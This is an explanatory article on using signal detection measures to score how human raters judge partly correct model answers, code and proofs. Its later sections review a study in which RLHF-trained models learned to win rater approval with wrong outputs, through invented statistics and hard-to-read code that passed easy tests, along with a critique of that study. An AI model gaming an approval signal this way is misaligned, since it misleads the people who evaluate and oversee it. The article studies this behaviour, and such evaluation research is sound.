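# Scoring partly correct answers, code and arguments when measuring what human raters approve

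## Measuring approval as a detection task

Signal detection theory is a statistical method for studying judgments that people make on uncertain evidence. It goes back to Gustav Fechner, who in the nineteenth century treated a sensation, such as how heavy a weight feels, as a noisy measurement. Its modern form dates from the early 1950s. Psychologists use it to study hearing and memory, and it has spread to radiology, factory inspection and research on juries. It separates sensitivity, which is how well a judge tells two kinds of item apart, from bias, which is how ready the judge is to give one verdict rather than the other. A plain percentage combines the two.

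The same separation matters for people who rate language model outputs. Developers ask raters whether an answer, a program or an argument is correct, and use the verdicts to train and compare models. A rater approves an output by judging it correct and rejects it by judging it incorrect. To find out whether raters approve the right things, a researcher also needs a reference label for each output, which is the researcher's own decision, made independently of the rater, on whether the output is correct. Long outputs often mix right and wrong parts, which makes them hard to label. The measures are easiest to learn on outputs that are easy to label, so those come first.

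### What a single approval rate leaves open

If raters approve 40% of wrong answers, they may be bad at telling right from wrong, or they may be reluctant to reject answers. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, and both approve 40 of the wrong ones. Ana approves 95 of the right answers, while Ben approves only 40. Ben approves right and wrong answers at the same rate, so his verdicts give no information about whether an answer is right. Ana can tell right from wrong fairly well, but she approves many wrong answers because she wants strong evidence before she rejects anything.

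Ben and Ana have the same 40% figure but need different remedies. Ben needs more expertise, more time or better tools for checking, while Ana needs to reject more readily. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example from industry. Quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because their bias changes. Remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors were losing their ability to see faults.

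Verdicts on wrong answers alone could not have distinguished Ana from Ben. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) illustrates this with a memory test in which someone studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and is asked whether they saw each one before. A person with an excellent memory would score 100%, but so would an amnesiac who says yes to everything. The test can distinguish them only if it also includes new faces. Likewise, a study of approval has to show raters both correct and incorrect outputs and report the results for each.

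Averaging the two results into one accuracy score does not solve the problem either. Wixted compares a person who gets 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones right with a person who gets 98% of the old and 50% of the new right. The first person's accuracy is 84% and the second's is 74%, but under the theory's standard assumptions they are equally able to tell old from new and differ only in how readily they say "old".

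### The four outcomes

The signal is whatever the judge is trying to detect. For raters who look for mistakes, the natural signal is an incorrect output, and "reject" is the positive response, which reports a detection. Two kinds of output and two verdicts make four outcomes. The table counts these outcomes for 80 sound answers and 60 answers that each contain a major error, all from an invented data set of 200.

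| | Rater rejects | Rater approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect output (major error) | Hit: 42 | Miss: 18 | 60 |
| Correct output (sound) | False alarm: 8 | Correct approval: 72 | 80 |

Two rates summarize the rater's decisions. The hit rate, H, is the share of incorrect outputs that the rater rejects, here 42/60 = 0.70. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the rater rejects, here 8/80 = 0.10. The miss rate is 1 − H, and the rate of correct approvals is 1 − F. Because H and F have separate denominators, adding more correct outputs to the set would not by itself change either rate, but it would change the overall approval rate.

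### Two curves and a cut-off

The theory assumes that each output leaves the rater with an impression of how wrong it is, on a line from "looks fine" at the left to "clearly mistaken" at the right. Some correct outputs are awkwardly worded or surprising and look worse than they are, so the impressions left by correct outputs spread out in a bell-shaped normal distribution. The impressions left by incorrect outputs form a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right. The curves overlap because some wrong answers look better than some right ones. The rater sets a cut-off on the line and rejects any output whose impression falls to the right of it.

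The hit rate is then the share of the area under the incorrect-output curve that lies to the right of the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the corresponding share for the correct-output curve. Moving the cut-off left raises both rates, and moving it right lowers both. Raising the hit rate while lowering the false-alarm rate requires reducing the overlap between the curves.

To recover this picture from the two rates one needs a function called z, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It takes a proportion and returns the point on a standard normal curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that has that proportion of the curve to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Any spreadsheet has it. The two measures are

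d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first, pronounced "d-prime", measures sensitivity as the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. A value of 0 means that the rater cannot tell incorrect outputs from correct ones, and larger values mean better discrimination. The second, c, measures bias as the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the curves, also in standard deviations. When c is positive, the cut-off is to the right of the midpoint, so the rater demands more evidence before rejecting and leans towards approving. When c is negative, the rater leans towards rejecting.

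For the invented answers, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.10) is −1.282. Hence

d′ = 0.524 − (−1.282) ≈ 1.81

c = −½ (0.524 − 1.282) ≈ 0.38

In the picture, the correct outputs are centred at 0 and the incorrect ones at 1.81, so the midpoint is at 0.90. The cut-off is at 1.28, 0.38 to the right of the midpoint. This rater discriminates fairly well and leans towards approval. With only 140 answers, the estimate of d′ is imprecise, and the usual large-sample approximation gives a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 2.3.

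The same formulas give Ana a d′ of 1.90 and a c of 0.70. Ben has a d′ of 0 and a c of −0.25, which is a slight lean towards rejecting, although he approves as many wrong answers as she does. If Ana moved her cut-off to the midpoint, she would approve about 17 of the 100 wrong answers instead of 40, but she would also reject about 17 right ones instead of 5. Ben cannot make this trade-off, because he rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate wherever he sets his cut-off.

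"Bias" is a technical term here, and a c other than 0 is not necessarily a mistake. Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, explains how the best cut-off depends on how common each kind of item is and on the gains and losses from each verdict. The table has 80 sound answers and 60 bad ones, so a rater who minded both errors equally would do best with a c of about 0.16. The rater's c of 0.38 would be ideal for someone who thinks that rejecting a sound answer is about one and a half times as bad as approving a wrong one. Whether that view is sensible depends on what the answers are for.

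### Assumptions and extreme rates

If the two curves are normal and equally wide, d′ stays the same wherever the rater puts the cut-off. Otherwise, d′ changes with the cut-off even when the overlap between the curves does not. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width the more doubtful assumption. Researchers cannot test it with approve-or-reject verdicts alone and need graded ratings, for instance from "certainly wrong" to "certainly right", which show how hits and false alarms trade off at several cut-offs. The curve for incorrect outputs may well be wider than the curve for correct ones, since some mistakes are obvious and others are very hard to notice.

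d′ can't be computed when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This would happen with a rater who rejected none of the 80 sound answers. Two corrections are common. The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to the count of hits and to the count of false alarms, and adds 1 to the number of items in each group. The other changes only extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the size of the group. With the hits still at 42 of 60, both give this rater a d′ of about 3.02. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the log-linear correction may be more satisfactory, and that its advocates apply it whether or not a rate is extreme. It would lower d′ from 1.81 to 1.77 for the data in the table, but the figures above don't include it.

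### Conventions that differ between papers

The terms for these rates vary enough between papers to reverse a conclusion, and the most common confusion is over "false positive". If rejection is the positive response, a false positive is a sound answer that the rater rejects. Many papers on language models instead take acceptance as the positive response, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the rater accepts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) uses the term this way for human raters, and *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) does so for language models that grade answers. The second paper's manual check of 100 grading decisions on mathematics found that the model Gemma-2-27b had a false-positive rate of 15% and no false negatives, which the paper describes as "permissive" grading. The rater in the table has a false-positive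 rate of 10% in one usage and 30% in the other. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) avoids the ambiguity with the terms "false-accept rate" and "false-reject rate", although it counts checklist items rather than whole answers.

The sign of c is even less stable, as two 2026 papers on language models acting as judges show. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five models check recommendations that were either correct or contained a planted error. It treats the flawed recommendation as the signal and "reject" as the positive response, as above, so its negative c means a lean towards rejecting. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images. It treats the correct answer as the signal and "accept" as the positive response, so a lower c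 means more willingness to accept. Switching between the two schemes reverses the sign of c but leaves its size and d′ unchanged.

Once the signs are made consistent, the two papers show shifts in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues varied how much detail the judge saw about the steps that the recommending model claimed to have taken. With the longest accounts, the judges' accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 and c went from −0.94 to −1.58, but d′ did not fall (2.42 at the start, 2.68 at the end). The judges had become more inclined to reject work, and they rejected more correct work as a result. However, part of the steadiness in d′ comes from the log-linear correction for extreme rates. At the most detailed level, the judges caught every planted error in the 285 flawed items, which the correction converts to a z of about 2.92, a figure that depends on the number of items. A d′ estimated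 that close to the ceiling could hide a real change in ability.

Cai and colleagues added a plausible explanation to an answer and left the answer itself unchanged. The judges then rejected wrong answers less often, by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points on average, and also rejected fewer right ones. Accuracy dropped by less than two points because the judges accepted nearly as many extra right answers as extra wrong ones. Average d′ did not clearly change. Average c moved about 0.4 towards acceptance, which the paper reports as a negative shift but would be positive in the convention used here. Neither experiment had human judges, so the results illustrate the method but do not settle how people behave.

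Some authors also leave the minus sign out of the formula for c. Wixted's article contains both versions. In its text, a person who readily says "old" has a c of −1, but its formula and tables give such people positive values. WISE's *Signal Detection*, an online statistics tutorial, measures the "criterion" from the centre of the noise curve instead of from the midpoint. For a person with a hit rate of 0.82 and a false-alarm rate of 0.24, it gives 0.71, while the formula above gives −0.10. "Sensitivity" also has a second meaning in medical testing, where it is the hit rate alone. It is safest to recalculate any published figure from H and F, or from the raw counts.

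To calculate H or F, though, every output has to be placed in one of the table's two rows. The invented set contains 60 more answers, with only minor errors, that don't clearly belong in either row. The formulas for d′ and c assume that each output is either correct or incorrect, but they don't specify how to classify a partly correct answer.

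## What makes an answer, a program or an argument incorrect

The researcher has to decide what counts as an error before putting the 60 answers with minor errors in either row of the table. This depends on the kind of output. An answer can make a false claim or leave something out, a program can behave incorrectly when it runs, and an argument can include a step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. For programs alone, researchers have at least three ways of reaching a reference label, and these often produce different labels for the same program.

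### Answers

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Taking both raises the risk of serious bleeding, so doctors generally advise a different painkiller.

An answer might state that warfarin does not interact with painkillers. A false claim like this is the easiest flaw to label, because a checker can compare it with a medical reference work. Another answer might state that a large trial found the combination safe for up to five days, without naming the trial. A checker who searches and finds nothing still can't be certain that no such trial exists, so the researcher needs a rule for whether to count such unsupported claims as errors. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, a study of how people judge chatbot errors, point out that a statement which sources neither support nor contradict is not necessarily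 an error. The rule is usually stricter when the task is to answer from a given document, where anything the document does not support is an error, even if it is true.

A rater's score depends on which rule defines an incorrect answer. If a rater rejects an answer because she can't find the trial it cites, the rejection is a hit under a strict rule that counts unverifiable claims as errors, but a false alarm under a rule that counts only proven falsehoods.

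An answer can also be incorrect because of what it omits, even if no sentence in it is wrong. "Take it with food, and no more than 1,200 mg a day" is ordinary advice about ibuprofen, but it omits the bleeding risk. To label omissions, the researcher needs a list of the points a good answer must contain, and should write it before reading any outputs. Otherwise the list tends to follow what the outputs mention. Every answer leaves something out, so the list should include only points that would change what the person does.

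Statements that are each true can be misleading together. An answer might say that ibuprofen is sold without a prescription, that millions of people use it, and that untreated pain is bad for recovery. Most readers would conclude that they can take it. If that conclusion is wrong, a checker who goes through the answer one sentence at a time will miss the error. The checker has to work out what readers would conclude and check that too. One way is to show the answer to several people, ask them the original question and compare their replies with the truth. This takes more work than looking up facts, and the label then depends partly on who the readers are.

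Oliveira and colleagues list further types of flaw. Referential errors are sources that the model invents or credits to the wrong author, and inferential errors are bad conclusions drawn from good premises. A claim may be true even if the model invented its source. Such an answer is correct if the label covers only the claim, but incorrect if it also covers the evidence.

Raters need to know which of these flaws count. In three rounds of chatbot evaluation, Oliveira and colleagues found that evaluators often failed to separate correctness, relevance, bias and whether an answer had any basis in sources. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on how well-formed an answer looked. If raters judge several qualities at once and the reference label covers only false claims, some of their apparent misses and false alarms come from this difference in criteria.

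### Programs

Programs seem easier to label because a researcher can run them. The usual method is to run a set of tests, each of which gives the program an input and compares its output with the expected one. The strictest rule labels a program correct only if it passes every test.

Passing tests is only partial evidence that a program is correct, because any set of tests checks only some of the things the program should do. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how tests support claims that a patch, a change to existing code, is correct. It calls a patch "plausible" if it passes a given set of tests and "correct" only if it does what its users require. Much of its recent evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems reported in open-source projects. A model receives the problem report and the project's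 code and writes a patch, and the benchmark counts the problem as solved if the patch passes that problem's tests.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) re-examined 877 patches from three systems, all of which had already passed the benchmark's tests. When the researchers ran all of the developers' tests, not only those the benchmark used, they found that 68 of the patches (8%) were wrong. They then used a tool called PatchDiff, which generates tests that make a patch behave differently from the developers' fix. It flagged 260 patches (30%), 215 of which had passed the developers' tests. A patch can behave differently from the developers' fix and still be correct, because an issue report often leaves some behaviour unspecified. The researchers inspected 77 flagged patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

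Wu and colleagues note that adding tests can change labels in only one direction. If the programs stay the same and each must pass every test, extra tests can move outputs from the table's "correct" row to its "incorrect" row but never back. If a rater approved most of the outputs that move, his miss rate would go up even though his verdicts had not changed. The new labels are better only if the new tests are fair, and some tests reject valid solutions (see the discussion of label errors).

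A milder rule scores a program by the share of tests it passes. This distinguishes a program that fails one test in 34 from one that fails them all, but the percentage depends heavily on which tests the author wrote. On a yes-or-no problem, a program that always prints NO passes every test whose expected answer is NO. Patches have a similar problem. Their tests usually include some that check the reported fault and many more that check that nothing else has broken. A patch that changes nothing would pass all of the second kind. A single percentage combines the two kinds, and Wu and colleagues recommend reporting them separately.

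A third way to label a program is to ask a maintainer, one of the people responsible for a project's code, whether the change is fit to merge. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, compared this label with test results in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to add a change to a project. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the 31 that had failed to check whether the tests rejected good patches.

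Maintainers don't always agree with earlier maintainers, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided the AI patches' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. This adjustment narrowed the gap between the maintainers' scores and the higher test scores from about 35 percentage points to about 24. About half of the patches that passed the tests would still not have been merged. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of the 27 problems that METR checked.

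The adjustment is rough because it assumes that the maintainers reject good AI patches exactly as often as good human ones. METR notes that some maintainers may have recognized the old human patches, which would make 68% too high and the adjusted gap too large. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the AI patches look better. The newest model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the gap may have changed since then.

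More importantly, maintainers judge more than correctness. They could reject a patch because it did not solve the problem, because it broke other code, or because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Only the first two make a program incorrect in the usual sense. METR's *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025) has the same mixture. METR's own staff checked patches for five kinds of failure. One was missing or wrong core functionality, and the others were inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting problems and other weaknesses in the code. A rater who rejects a working but untidy patch therefore makes a false alarm if the reference label comes from tests, and scores a hit if it comes from maintainers.

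Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, tries to combine the two kinds of label in a benchmark called FrontierCode. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers wrote the criteria for each task and marked some of them as "blockers", which would stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. One task asked for a new function that all of a program's warnings should go through. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. Users see the same output either way, so the patch is correct by their standard. But it failed one of the maintainers' blockers and scored zero, because the directly printed lines would still go to the old place if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings.

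Maintainers also let bad changes through. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined patches by coding agents that were supposed to make programs run faster. The researchers measured 30 merged patches, and nine gave no significant speed-up on the main task or made the program slower. Many of the fixes came with their own tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown that the fix did anything. FrontierCode checks for this fault by requiring that an agent's tests fail on the original code. Because a merge only shows that someone accepted the change, it is a rater's verdict more than a reference label.

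Tests and expert judgment also disagree about some security fixes. In *SecProbe* (2026), which tests coding agents on software vulnerabilities, an expert judged 8 of 100 patches that had passed the tests to be incomplete. The expert's role was to settle cases where two earlier ratings of a patch differed widely, so the eight may not include incomplete patches that both earlier judges missed. Eight per cent is far below the half that METR's maintainers rejected. Much of the difference is probably because the expert asked only whether the vulnerability was fixed, while the maintainers also asked whether they would want the code.

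### Arguments and proofs

An argument can reach a true conclusion through faulty reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both 6s gets 1/4, which is right, but the same method turns 13/35 into 1/5, which is wrong. Whether the pupil's answer of 1/4 is correct depends on whether the reference label covers the conclusion or the reasoning. A checker can easily label the conclusion using only the right answer, but someone competent has to read every line to label the reasoning. Proofs generally need the reasoning labelled, because the person who asks for one usually knows the conclusion already.

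Once the label covers reasoning, the researcher has to decide what to do with the lines that come after a mistake. Here is an invented argument about filling a water tank that measures 3 m by 2 m by 1.5 m:

| Step | Is the statement true? | Does it follow from the steps before? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The tank's volume is 8 cubic metres. | No, it is 9 | No |
| 2. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the tank holds 8,000 litres. | No, 9,000 | Yes |
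| 3. The pump delivers 100 litres a minute, so filling takes 80 minutes. | No, 90 | Yes |
| 4. The pump starts at noon, so the tank will be full before 2 p.m. | Yes | Yes |

The conclusion is true, so the argument counts as correct if only the conclusion is labeled. If the checker labels each step by whether it is true, three of the four steps are wrong. If the checker asks only whether each step follows from the ones before, the only mistake is the multiplication in step 1, and steps 2 and 3 are false because they build on it. A rater who marks only step 1 has therefore found every mistake if steps are judged by whether they follow, but only one of three if they are judged by whether they are true.

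Many studies and examiners look for the first wrong step and leave the rest unlabelled, which avoids deciding whether an error makes later steps wrong. This works well when each line depends on the one before, but less well when an argument has separate branches. If a proof combines two independent lemmas (smaller results proved on the way), an error in the first doesn't affect the second, and stopping at that error leaves the second unexamined. The alternative is to record which steps rely on which, and to count a later step as wrong because of an earlier error only if it relies on the faulty step.

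Checking whether later lines follow from a faulty one can also be pointless, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. If line 5 of a proof contradicts line 2, every later line is a formally valid inference, however absurd. In such proofs, everything after the first wrong step is weak evidence about the prover's skill or the rater's.

The first wrong step can also be hard to find. A proof may state at line 3, without giving a reason, that a function is always positive, and then use this at line 9. If the statement is false, line 3 is the first error. If it's true but hard to prove, some checkers will call line 3 an error, others a gap, and others an acceptable shortcut. A gap is like an unsupported claim in an answer, and it also needs a rule.

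Examiners traditionally give partial marks for partly correct work. In schools, they commonly give "follow-through" marks, which reward a correct method applied to a wrong earlier result. With these marks, the argument about the tank would lose a mark at step 1 and keep the others. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, each proof earns up to seven points, and a proof that is complete except for a small case may earn six.

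Such marks measure how much of a solution is present, which is not quite the same as how wrong the output is. A blank page and a fluent proof that establishes nothing may both earn zero, but a rater would reject the blank page at once and might well approve the proof. A six-point proof is still incomplete, so a researcher who wants a binary label has to decide whether six points are enough. METR collected something like partial marks when it asked maintainers to estimate, from 0 to 100%, how far each patch had progressed towards being fit to merge. The human patches averaged about 90%, although the maintainers would have merged only 68% of them, so many of the rejected patches were evidently near misses.

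### How Wen and colleagues labelled answers and programs

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, tests whether training on human approval makes wrong outputs more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's verdicts on outputs, train a second model to imitate those verdicts, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. The study compares two models before and after this training, one that answers questions and one that writes programs.

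The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments. The researchers kept two of each question's four answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. Three to five people without a time limit had decided which answer was right. The model chose an answer and wrote an argument for it, and the researchers labelled the output correct if the model chose the right answer.

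The argument therefore played no part in the label, which matters because the models often made things up. One trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and the rater agreed because of them. Had the model invented the same figures to support the right answer, the output would have counted as correct, and rejecting it because of the invented figures would have counted as a false alarm. The label fits the raters' task, which was to decide which answer was right, but it means that the results on QuALITY cover only wrong choices and don't measure how often raters accept bad evidence for right ones.

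The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of coding exercises with an average of 34 tests each. A program was correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests. As an automatic stand-in for human approval during training, the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the problem's two easiest tests. They chose two because people checking programs in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests.

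For QuALITY, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers as raters through the freelance site Upwork, gave each a training round of 10 arguments, and kept 35. Many were teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes to judge each output, although reading a whole passage would take about 15 minutes. For APPS, the researchers began with 20 computing and electronics students, and 10 remained after training. These students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. No rater saw the same question twice or knew which model had produced an output.

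Raters chose one of five levels of confidence that the output was correct, from 0% to 100%. Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval, so "unsure" counted as rejection. The payments discouraged raters from choosing "unsure", which always earned $2, while a correct verdict on a program earned $9 with full confidence and $4 with 75%. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the confidence levels as true probabilities.

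Each dataset contributed 250 questions. For 200 of them, the researchers chose cases in which the outputs from before and after training were either both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers. In the other 50, one output was right and the other wrong, and the researchers reweighted the results to match the models' ordinary performance. They calculated how often raters approved wrong outputs using only the questions both models got wrong, roughly 100 per dataset. This keeps the questions equally hard for the two models but doesn't ensure that their wrong outputs are equally wrong.

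On APPS, raters approved 29.6% of the wrong programs before training and 47.9% after. On QuALITY, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one version of the training and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. Correctness hardly changed. Nine of the ten programming raters made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, so the increase didn't come from just a few people. The raters put in no less effort on these programs, spending slightly longer on each one (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for correct outputs, correctness improved and the raters' approval of wrong outputs rose much less.

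In signal detection terms, the miss rate on APPS rose from 0.296 to 0.479, so the hit rate fell from 0.704 to 0.521. Whether the raters lost sensitivity or became more lenient depends on the false-alarm rate (the share of right programs they rejected), which is not among the measures in the paper but can be estimated from other figures. The overall approval rate for programs rose by 14.3 points, and the rate of wrong verdicts rose by 14.4. If correctness stayed the same, rejecting fewer right programs would have raised approval and reduced errors. The nearly equal increases therefore imply that almost all of the extra approvals went to wrong programs and that the false-alarm rate barely moved. In that case d′ fell by about 0.48, as z(H) dropped from 0.54 to 0.05, and c rose by half as much, about 0.24, towards approval. These estimates are rough because the miss rates come from a subset of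 the programs and the approval and error rates from the whole set. They suggest that the trained model's programs were harder to judge, and that the change was not only one of leniency.

### What an all-or-nothing label discards

Wen and colleagues describe several pairs of programs in detail. In each pair, both programs were wrong under the APPS rule, and the trained model's program got past a rater. The pairs look very different once the share of the official tests that each program passed is set beside the label:

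| Pair | Tests passed, before training | Tests passed, after training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 26.8% |
| B | 34.2% | 44.7% |
| C | 58.1% | 32.6% |
| D | 58.3% | 26.8% |

The figures for pair D, 58.3% and 26.8%, almost certainly describe one pair of programs, but they are the ones most likely to mislead a reader of the paper. They appear in the caption to a worked example, where the trained model is said to have "a substantially lower unit test passing rate on the original APPS dataset". That sounds like an average over the whole dataset. The paper is not explicit, but the sentence describes the two programs shown, and the captions for the other pairs give different rates in the same way. The figures are therefore not evidence that training made the model's programs worse on average, and in pairs A and B the trained model's program was the better of the two.

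If a program must pass every test to count as correct, all eight programs are incorrect, and so is a program that fails one test in 34. Approving a program with one obscure fault then counts as the same miss as approving one that fails every test. The first rater may have checked carefully and still missed the fault, while the second can hardly have checked at all.

This can distort comparisons between two models as well as between two raters. Suppose, with invented figures, that raters approve 20% of badly wrong programs and 60% of nearly right ones, and that training changes neither rate. If 24% of the wrong programs are nearly right before training, the overall miss rate is 29.6%. If training raises that share to 70%, the miss rate becomes 48%, almost exactly the increase on APPS. The miss rate rises because more of the wrong programs are nearly right, even though the raters judge programs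 at each level of quality as well as before.

The real data probably don't fit the story so neatly. In pairs C and D, the trained model's program was further from correct and still fooled the rater. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small, separately named pieces that make code easier to follow) and more complicated control flow. In pair C, the program from before training was clearly structured, and the rater spotted a missing condition. The rater couldn't follow the trained model's tangled program, so they wrote three tests, and it passed them all.

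The reward also explains which parts of the trained programs worked. The model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests, and people checking programs mostly write easy tests. Training therefore pushed the programs towards being correct on the cases people check, even if they failed on others. The share of official tests passed wouldn't fully reveal this, because it counts easy and hard tests equally. A researcher would need to know which tests each program failed, and an all-or-nothing label doesn't record how many failed or which kind. Average pass rates for the wrong programs before and after training would at least show how much of the increase from 29.6% to 47.9% came from programs that were nearly right.

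The label also leaves out readability, because the tests don't check how a program is written. A maintainer would have marked the program down for its tangled code.

### Doubts about the training

The most serious challenge to the study concerns how the models were trained. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code and found that training had cut off much of the text the models needed. On QuALITY, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never saw the passage at all. In those conditions a model can learn only to sound right. The critics wrote that these issues would be major bugs in a production system, and argued that the original paper had described its set-up as ordinary practice.

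Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the two QuALITY versions with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2) and a few other changes. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, where the original study had found no improvement. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but unlike the original model, this one didn't trade accuracy for reward. So the missing text explains why the model failed to learn, but the newer model or another of the changes also made a difference. They did not run the other QuALITY version or a corrected version of the programming experiment, or repeat the human ratings.

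On APPS the problem was smaller. The training cut off the problem description in roughly 30% to 35% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect on programming. The original researchers reply in the same post that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They stand by their claim that the study illustrates unintended deception, but accept that where "unintended" begins is open to argument.

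The dispute is about what ordinary training does to a model, and the critics have the stronger case on QuALITY. It matters less for the ratings. Ten students with ten minutes each approved 47.9% of the trained model's wrong programs, and this still measures how people judge that kind of output, whatever produced it. But the dispute does affect what kind of output the students were judging. A model that never received the end of a problem description may write programs that handle the part it received and fail on the rest, and a single label of "incorrect" does not record that these programs are partly correct in this particular way.

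## One label for the whole response: strict and tolerant thresholds

A researcher can give a partly correct output a single label by setting a response-level threshold, a rule for how many errors, or how serious an error, make the whole output incorrect. A strict threshold for code counts a program as correct only if it passes every test. For answers, a researcher may prefer a tolerant threshold that allows small faults. The choice of threshold changes both d′ and c, sometimes by a lot, even when the raters' verdicts stay the same.

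### Three rules for the same 200 answers

The invented set of 200 answers contains 80 sound answers, 60 with a major error and 60 with only minor errors. The rater's d′ of 1.81 and c of 0.38 come from the first two groups. Here, an error is major if it could lead readers to harm themselves or take away the wrong answer to their question, and minor otherwise. An answer about warfarin that denies the bleeding risk has a major error, while one that explains the risk correctly but gives the wrong year for ibuprofen's launch has a minor one. The same rater rejected 18 of the 60 answers with only minor errors.

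| Kind of answer | Number | Rejected | Approved | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80 | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| Minor errors only | 60 | 18 | 42 | 30% |
| Major error | 60 | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| All | 200 | 68 | 132 | 34% |

The rater rejects more often as the errors get worse. But the formulas for d′ and c take only two rates, so the researcher has to group the middle row with the major errors, group it with the sound answers, or leave it out.

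| Rule | Incorrect | Correct | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: any error makes an answer incorrect | 120 | 80 | 60/120 = 0.50 | 8/80 = 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Tolerant: only a major error does | 60 | 140 | 42/60 = 0.70 | 26/140 = 0.19 | 1.42 | 0.18 |
| Answers with minor errors dropped | 60 | 80 | 42/60 = 0.70 | 8/80 = 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |

The strict rule moves the 60 middling answers into the incorrect group. The false-alarm rate involves only sound answers, so it stays at 0.10. The hit rate falls from 0.70 to 0.50, because the rater rejected only 30% of the middling answers, which make up half of the enlarged group. Since z(0.50) is 0, d′ is 1.28 and c is 0.64. By this measure the rater is noticeably worse at telling right from wrong, and much readier to approve, than when only the two clear groups were scored.

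Under the tolerant rule the same 60 answers count as correct, and the hit rate stays at 0.70. The false-alarm rate nearly doubles to 0.186, because the 18 rejected answers with minor errors are added to the 8 rejected sound ones. z(0.186) is −0.894, so d′ is 0.524 + 0.894 = 1.42 and c is −½ (0.524 − 0.894) = 0.18. Sensitivity again looks lower than 1.81, but the rater now seems less lenient than before. The 18 extra false alarms are all rejections of answers that contain an error.

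Dropping the middle group gives the highest d′ because it removes the hardest cases. Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. A diagnostic test looks better when they try it only on people who are plainly ill or plainly healthy. The d′ of 1.81 is a correct measure of how well this rater separates sound answers from badly wrong ones, but not of how the rater would do on the whole set, since 30% of the answers are missing.

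The three d′ values come from one set of verdicts, and the gaps between them would be about the same size with 20,000 answers instead of 200. The gaps are therefore not due to chance, even though the 95% interval around each value extends about 0.4 to 0.5 either side with 200 answers.

### Why c changes when the rater does not

The rater's cut-off is 1.28 in all three calculations. As before, sound answers are centred at 0 and answers with major errors at 1.81. The same arithmetic gives a centre of 0.76 for answers with minor errors.

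c is the distance from the cut-off to the midpoint between the correct and incorrect curves, and the threshold determines which answers make up each curve. The strict rule moves the centre of the incorrect curve from 1.81 to 1.28. This puts the midpoint at 0.64, which is 0.64 to the left of the cut-off. Under the tolerant rule, the correct curve also includes answers that look slightly wrong, so its centre and the midpoint both move towards the cut-off, and the distance shrinks to 0.18.

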